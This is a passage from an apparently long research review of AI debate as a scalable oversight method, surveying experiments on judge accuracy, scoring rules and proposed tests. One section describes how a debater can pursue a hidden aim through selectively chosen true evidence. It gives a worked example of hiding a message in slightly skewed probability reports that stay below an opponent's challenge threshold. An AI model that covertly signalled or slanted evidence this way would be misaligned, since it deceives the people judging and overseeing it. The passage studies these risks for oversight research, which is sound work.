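Accuracy was also higher when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. If the two groups of judges were about equal in size, overall accuracy was only about 52%, even though the debaters were supposed to stick to the facts.

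Courts have long relied on advocates who present contested evidence in the light most favourable to their own side. Michael and colleagues review common criticisms of this system, including that verdicts depend on the lawyers' skill and that prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence. Using two copies of the same model as debaters would remove most of these differences. Both sides could still distort the facts, however, and Michael and colleagues consider it an open question when a judge weighing two opposing accounts will reach the truth.

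### A correct verdict with a slanted transcript

In the detective debates, style could lead judges to the wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue) considers how a debater can influence a judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is right and every claim is accurate. Suppose a debater is arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe, and has many different pieces of evidence that would prove it. If the debater also wants to blame the damage on neglected maintenance, they can choose the pieces that point that way. The judge then reaches the right verdict about safety, but also forms a view on maintenance that nobody debated.

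Holland and colleagues describe the debater as maximising

Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is how much the hidden aim matters to the debater. If many arguments would win, the debater can pick the winning argument that does most for Ψ.

They prove this is possible in a mathematical version of debate. In each round, the debater reports the probability that the next step of a long calculation will produce a 1, and the step's result is then drawn at random using that probability. An opponent can challenge a report that is too far from the truth. As an invented example, suppose the true probability is always 50% and the opponent notices only errors above two percentage points. The debater can then report 51% to send one hidden message and 49% to send another.

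| Rounds | Expected 1s, first message | Expected 1s, second message | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 49 | ±5 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 | ±50 |

The signal is indistinguishable from chance after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 anyone can read it by counting the 1s, even though no single report was inaccurate enough to challenge. Letting the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds would expose this pattern, but the judge would have to check more.

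No people took part in this work. It measures how much information a transcript carries about something outside the question, whether or not a reader notices. It doesn't show how much people's beliefs would change. The bridge example still shows a risk that accuracy scores can't detect. In the road charge debate, a debater could use genuine figures to prove that another city's charge reduced traffic, while choosing figures that suggest it also ruined local shops. An experiment that scored only the traffic question would count this debate as a success.

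### Facts, forecasts and values

The road charge debate mixes questions of fact, prediction and value. Whether a charge reduced traffic in another city is a question of fact, which already has an answer even though people dispute it. The effect of a new charge is a prediction, so its answer doesn't exist yet. Whether that effect is worth the cost is a question of value, which may never have an agreed answer.

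All four experiments with human judges tested questions of fact or explanation whose answers the researchers already had.

| Experiment | What the judge had to decide | Where the answer key came from |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | How a physical system behaves | A book of physics problems and the team's own analysis |
| Carro and colleagues | Facts about technologies | Specialist sources such as NASA |
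| Rahman and colleagues | Contested claims about health and climate | Sources the researchers considered reliable |
| Liu and colleagues | Who committed a fictional crime | The story's solution |

In each case, the source was missing only for the judge. The experimenters needed one to score the verdicts, and they avoided questions without a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues found several physics problems unsuitable when, while preparing the dishonest side's case, they noticed that a different answer was also reasonable. They also wanted to avoid a question about slinky springs, because videos showed what happened but their debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation. Scientists regularly face questions with more than one reasonable answer and observations they can't convincingly explain.

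One of Carro and colleagues' questions is about what the consultancy McKinsey has forecast for quantum computing. The true statement is that McKinsey expects there to be 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, and the false one is that it expects only the first by then. The right answer depends on what McKinsey published, so it will stay the same however many quantum computers exist in 2030.

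Researchers could test real forecasts by waiting for the outcome, but they would have to choose the scoring rule carefully. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an event with a 98% chance of happening. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what actually happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues used for their judges, corrects this. On average, the honest debater scores

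0.98 × log₂(0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02) ≈ −0.14

and the dishonest one scores

0.98 × log₂(0.9999) + 0.02 × log₂(0.0001) ≈ −0.27

so honesty pays in the long run. It takes many forecasts to see the difference, however, and a decision about a road charge can't wait for the results.

Waiting doesn't help with value questions. Carro and colleagues left them out because a debate might change a judge's opinion without improving their judgement, and so would not provide a better signal for training models to be truthful. They point out that the subjects people hold the strongest views on, such as divisive political issues, often have no objective answer. Studying those subjects would need different measures, such as bias or fairness.

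A reader of *Debate update* raised a related difficulty, arguing that political and religious disagreements usually come from whole systems of belief, and that each side has assumptions that let it dismiss the other's best arguments. Even if a debate narrows a dispute over values to a single claim, two careful judges may still disagree about that claim, and an experimenter would have no answer key to show which of them was right.

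## What would justify carrying the quotation results over?

Suppose a council wants AI debates to inform its decision on a road charge, and a supporter of using debates cites the hidden-story experiments. The supporter says that judges who read debates with verified quotes chose the right answer more often than judges who had no help or questioned an assigned consultant. From this, the supporter concludes that debates would also help people judge factual disputes about traffic. That conclusion needs several further premises about traffic disputes, most of which researchers could test without running a full debate.

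| What has to be true in the new subject | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can check some evidence that bears on the answer | Specialists can point to records, data or tests that an outsider could confirm | Specialists agree on the answer but have nothing an outsider could confirm |
| This evidence favours the true answer | People looking for support for the true answer find convincing evidence more often than people looking for support for the false one | Both groups find it about equally often |
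| An honest debater can find it and fit it into the debate | Accuracy holds up as the body of evidence grows | Accuracy falls, although the decisive passage is still there |
| The source is usually right | Later and better evidence confirms what it says | Later evidence often overturns it |
| The judge can interpret the evidence | The judge usually answers correctly after seeing the best evidence for each side | The judge does no better than guessing |
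| The honest side's advantage survives training | Debaters become more persuasive and the judge stays accurate | Debaters become more persuasive and the judge makes more mistakes |

If one of these premises fails for a subject, the story experiments are poor evidence about it. Debate might still work there for another reason, as it did in the mathematics training, where nobody had a document to quote.

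### Testing the premises

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a check only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. By this standard, a document that the judge can look up is not automatically useful evidence. In the paper's example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule for clashes. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1 in *J* chance of exposing the problem.

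The organiser's own mistakes matter too, because each extra check is another chance to reject a sound schedule. Suppose that a bad schedule breaks one requirement in 20 and that the organiser rejects a schedule at the first failed check. The organiser then needs 59 independent random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. If the organiser wrongly fails a sound entry once in 100 checks, a sound schedule passes all 59 only about 55% of the time. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for a forecast about a road charge, so a judge could confirm every quoted traffic count without knowing how likely this was to expose a bad forecast.

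The next premise is that *h* exceeds *d*, meaning that the honest side is more likely to have a convincing quote. To estimate both numbers, an experimenter could have one group pick the three passages in a source that best support the true answer, and another pick the three that best support the false one. A separate panel would then rate the passages without hearing any arguments. But the experimenter has to know which answer is true, so the estimates would come from questions that experts can already settle. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar problem for oversight in general: people most want AI's help where expert judgement is unreliable, but they need reliable judgement to know whether the help is good.

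The judges matter as well as the evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of AI judges discussed their verdicts after reading a debate. When all the judges were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

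Finding the evidence gets harder as the source grows. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two sides together could quote up to 1.8% of an average story in each round. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater still failed to use important evidence when it was needed. If the source were 500 research papers of 40,000 characters each, the same number of quoted characters would cover 0.0025% of it per round. A larger allowance would help only if the judge had time to read more.

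A simple way to test whether judges can interpret the evidence is to give them everything that matters and see how well they judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They regard the hidden document as an artificial barrier, so they let the judge see the same question as the experts. They took questions from GPQA and two other sets of expert-level problems, kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right, and used two much weaker models as judges.

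| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two experts | 49.2% |
| Each expert's case, written independently | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the experts could change their minds | 62.1% |

A judge who tossed a coin between the experts' two answers would have scored 50%, and on average these judges did no better. Debate seems to have helped a lot, but on average it taught them only which answers were plausible, and nothing useful about which was right. The stronger of the two judges did better on GPQA, reaching 64% with one pair of experts and 69% with the other.

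The discussion format doesn't solve the problem of a weak judge either. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally reason in good faith and acknowledge that a dishonest expert could defeat both formats.

A judge who can't interpret the evidence might at least recognise this and report low confidence. In the human trial run by Khan and colleagues, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. But Michael and colleagues' judges were right in only 88% of the human debates where they reported at least 95% confidence. Anyone using debate in a new subject would have to measure again how often confident judges are right.

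The last premise concerns training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that a judge's random mistakes should cancel out over many training debates, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. It suggests trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but warns that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, researchers could check only whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, so they might miss unknown ones. The sketch also leaves open how small the systematic error has to be.

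### When the source can be wrong

In the simple model of quotes, accuracy falls when the source is sometimes wrong, even if every quote is genuine. Accuracy measured on stories needs the same correction, because it measures only how often debate leads the judge to the answer the source supports.

Suppose that debate finds the source's answer 75% of the time and the source is right 90% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. The judge can reach the truth by following a source that is right or by failing to follow one that is wrong:

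accuracy = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

More generally, if debate finds the source's answer with probability *q* and the source is right with probability *s*,

accuracy = *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)

| How often the source is right | Accuracy if debate finds its answer 75% of the time | Accuracy if debate finds its answer 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 55% | 59% |
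| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 45% | 41% |

Better debaters help less as the source becomes less accurate. With a source that is right 60% of the time, raising *q* by 20 points adds only four points to the judge's accuracy. If the source is wrong more often than right, better debaters make the judge less accurate, because they represent the source more faithfully. In the original example, a judge who could reach 72% accuracy alone would do better to ignore the debate.

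The formula assumes that the judge follows the source equally often whether the source is right or wrong. Honest debaters might expose a bad source, making the judge less likely to follow it. If the judge follows a wrong source only half the time, accuracy in the original example rises from 70% to 72.5%. But a faulty study can look more convincing than a sound one, perhaps because it leaves out awkward results. If the judge follows a wrong source 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 68% instead.

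Researchers would need two answer keys, one for what the source supports and one for what is true. With only the first, they could count an answer as correct when it only repeats an error in the source.

### Tests still to run

To test whether the story results extend to a scientific literature, an experimenter could choose medical questions that a large trial eventually settled and give debaters only the papers published before it. Some debates would use ten papers and others a thousand, and both collections would include the most informative papers. If judges' accuracy fell as the collection grew, it would probably be because honest debaters were missing the evidence or dishonest ones had more misleading results to choose from. Comparing each side's quotes could show which.

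The models' training data might already include the result of the later trial. Researchers could avoid this by using trials that finished after training ended, or by inventing a set of papers. Inventing the papers would let researchers control how often they conflict, but the papers might lack the kinds of error found in real research.

Another test would give debaters sources of unequal reliability and certify quotes from all of them in the same way. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent. On two-answer questions, they will disagree 42% of the time, and the better source will be right in about 86% of those disagreements. A judge who can't tell which source is better will be right in half of them. The experiment would show whether debaters can help the judge identify the more reliable source, something none of the story experiments required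 them to do.

Experimenters could easily study missing evidence with the existing stories by deleting the decisive passage before the debaters read the story and keeping the original answer key. If nothing else in the story pointed either way, a good judge should finish about 50% confident in either answer. A judge who finished at 90% would have treated the absence of a rebuttal as proof, and would be just as likely to do this for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues did not let human judges choose 50%, so this test would need a different scale.

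Outside fiction, people can often look for missing evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters on unsettled scientific questions might propose real experiments for the judge to carry out. Researchers could test this idea by withholding some experimental results and releasing each one when a debater asked for the experiment that produced it. They could then measure whether honest debaters asked for more informative experiments than dishonest ones.

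The hardest case may be knowledge that has no short justification, which Michael and colleagues call "inductive knowledge". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same concern about AI research, where a good researcher's sense of which project to pursue may be hard to defend step by step. Michael and colleagues say researchers may need to test debate on questions about such knowledge, or find another way to extract it.

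Knowledge of a language would make a good test. Two debaters could argue about which of two sentences sounds natural in a language the judge doesn't speak, and a large group of native speakers would supply the correct answer. Some answers would follow a rule in a grammar book, and others would be exceptions that speakers recognise but cannot explain. When the answer was an exception, the dishonest debater could quote the rule as evidence against it. If the honest debater won on the first kind of question and lost on the second, that would be good evidence that the quotation results don't extend to inductive knowledge. The experimenter could then let debaters show a certified record of their past answers, to see whether a track record can replace an explanation.

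### Measuring the incentive to be truthful

Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to give AIs an incentive to be honest. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's trials on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would score over 90% without supervising the AI at all.

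Their alternative, the agent score difference, compares the rewards for arguing each way:

agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*ᶠ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the same for the false answer. They come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If *p*ₜ is 0.8 and *p*ᶠ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

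Accuracy can mislead because it depends on how often consultants lie. This judge puts 0.8 on the truth when the consultant is honest and 0.4 when the consultant lies. The average is 0.6 if half the consultants lie and 0.76 if only one in ten does, although the judge is no better at resisting lies in the second case.

When identical models debate and write at the same time, each session already contains both sides, so the agent score difference gives the same information as the judge's score. The new measure therefore mostly changes the comparison with consultancy and doesn't overturn the main story results.

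Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school mathematics problems. The experts were stronger models than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some had a calculator that the judge lacked. There was no hidden document. Their results use a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*ᶠ) and has a maximum of 2.

| Format | Agent score difference | Extra belief that a truthful AI earns |
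|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 percentage points |
| Judge alone, rewarding agreement with its answer | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be truthful, but it beat the judge working alone by only seven to nine points. It beat consultancy by far more. The trial was small and used only one judge model, and the problems were easy enough for that judge to do well unaided.

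The measure also depends on models being able to lie convincingly when told to, and the researchers warn that a protocol may do well only where true answers are available. They suggest that later studies examine the worst cases as well as the average, since a single bad output from a very capable system could do great harm. For a transfer test, this would mean reporting the questions on which lying was rewarded most and checking whether those questions had little evidence to quote.

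### An experiment that separates the explanations

Studies so far have varied quote verification, the judge's access to the source and the judge's ability in separate experiments, with different questions and models. A single experiment could test every combination of verified or unverified quotes, a hidden or visible source, and a judge who is as capable as the debaters or weaker. Using both debate and assigned consultancy in each of these eight settings would give 16 conditions. The judge would also answer without help in each combination of source access and ability.

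The debaters, questions and word limits would stay the same in every condition. In the unverified conditions, experts could still quote, but no program would check the quotes, and the instructions would encourage dishonest experts to invent whatever they needed. Without that encouragement, a good result might only mean that the models were reluctant to lie.

Short stories would be a poor choice for this experiment because Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 92.5% when it could read them, which leaves little room for debate to help. Long technical documents would work better if they contained everything needed to answer the questions but took some skill to understand. The experimenter would also have to confirm that the debaters could answer them reliably.

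| Setting | What critics of the story experiments predict | What defenders predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden source, verified quotes, equal judge | Debate clearly helps | Debate clearly helps |
| Hidden source, verified quotes, weaker judge | Much of the benefit disappears | Most of the benefit remains |
| Hidden source, unverified quotes, either judge | Debate helps little or not at all | Debate helps much less, because the judge has little to check |
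| Visible source, equal judge, either kind of quote | Little benefit | Little benefit, because the judge needs little help |
| Visible source, verified quotes, weaker judge | Little benefit, because the judge already has the text | Clear benefit, because debaters direct the judge to the point that matters |
| Visible source, unverified quotes, weaker judge | Debate may mislead the judge | Some benefit, because the opponent can expose invented quotes |

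Critics and defenders mostly agree about what would happen if the source were hidden and the quote checker removed. A drop in accuracy would confirm that verification matters, but defenders already accept that debate needs something the judge can check. Experiments in which a weaker judge can see the source would be the most informative. If debate clearly helped that judge, it would be doing more than delivering hidden text. If it helped only when the source was hidden, the critics' explanation would be much stronger.

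Existing results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found large gains for some weaker judges with full access when the critic was better informed and the judge checked the critic's objections. Jiang and colleagues' judges also had full access, but on average they did no better than chance at choosing between the experts' answers.

The size of the ability gap probably matters, so two levels of judge may be too few. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier work on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given ability gap. Every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. An experiment with several levels of judge could show where the benefit of debate begins to disappear.

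Comparing debate with consultancy would help separate the value of an opponent from the value of the text. If verified quotes raised accuracy equally in both formats, they would be useful evidence but would not explain debate's lead. If they helped debate much more, the opponent would be the likely reason.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose accuracy is around 70% and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in debate's lead over consultancy between two settings. They would need about 660 independent judgements in each of the four conditions they compare, or roughly 10,500 for all 16 conditions. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, including training and practice rounds, which took more than a thousand hours. Researchers could run the full design with AI judges and use people only in the settings where the predictions differ most.

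### Scoring answers that arrive later

To test debate on real forecasts, researchers would first fix the question, the deadline and the rule for deciding the outcome. Judges would give a probability before and after reading the debate, and the researchers would score both once the outcome was known. The difference between the scores would show whether the debate had improved the forecast.

Besides the logarithmic score, researchers could use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a series of events each have a 70% chance of happening. A judge who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, while one whom the debates have pushed to 85% will score 0.2325. Researchers would need about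 290 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses this score to compare groups of AI forecasters. The groups did best when each member read different evidence before the discussion, and giving every member all the evidence hurt performance more than any other change to the design. On one set of questions, groups with divided evidence scored 0.221, while groups whose members read everything and exchanged reasons but not numerical probabilities scored 0.243.

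Those forecasters were cooperating. In most debate experiments, both sides read the same material, so each can expose what the other leaves out. If debaters had different documents, a dishonest one could hide an inconvenient result that nobody else had seen. A forecasting study could measure how much this matters by comparing debates where both sides see the same evidence with ones where each side sees different evidence.

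Policy forecasts raise a further problem, because many depend on a decision. A forecast that traffic will fall by 15% if a city introduces a charge can be scored only if the city introduces it. Researchers could collect forecasts for many cities and score those for the cities that went ahead, but these cities may have had worse traffic or better public transport than the rest. Good scores would then be weaker evidence about a city that is still undecided than about cities that chose a charge.

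Waiting for outcomes also makes training slow. Developers could instead train on past questions, using only documents from before each outcome, if the model had not already learned the outcome. They would still need unresolved questions to test whether the debaters had learned to forecast or only to persuade that judge.
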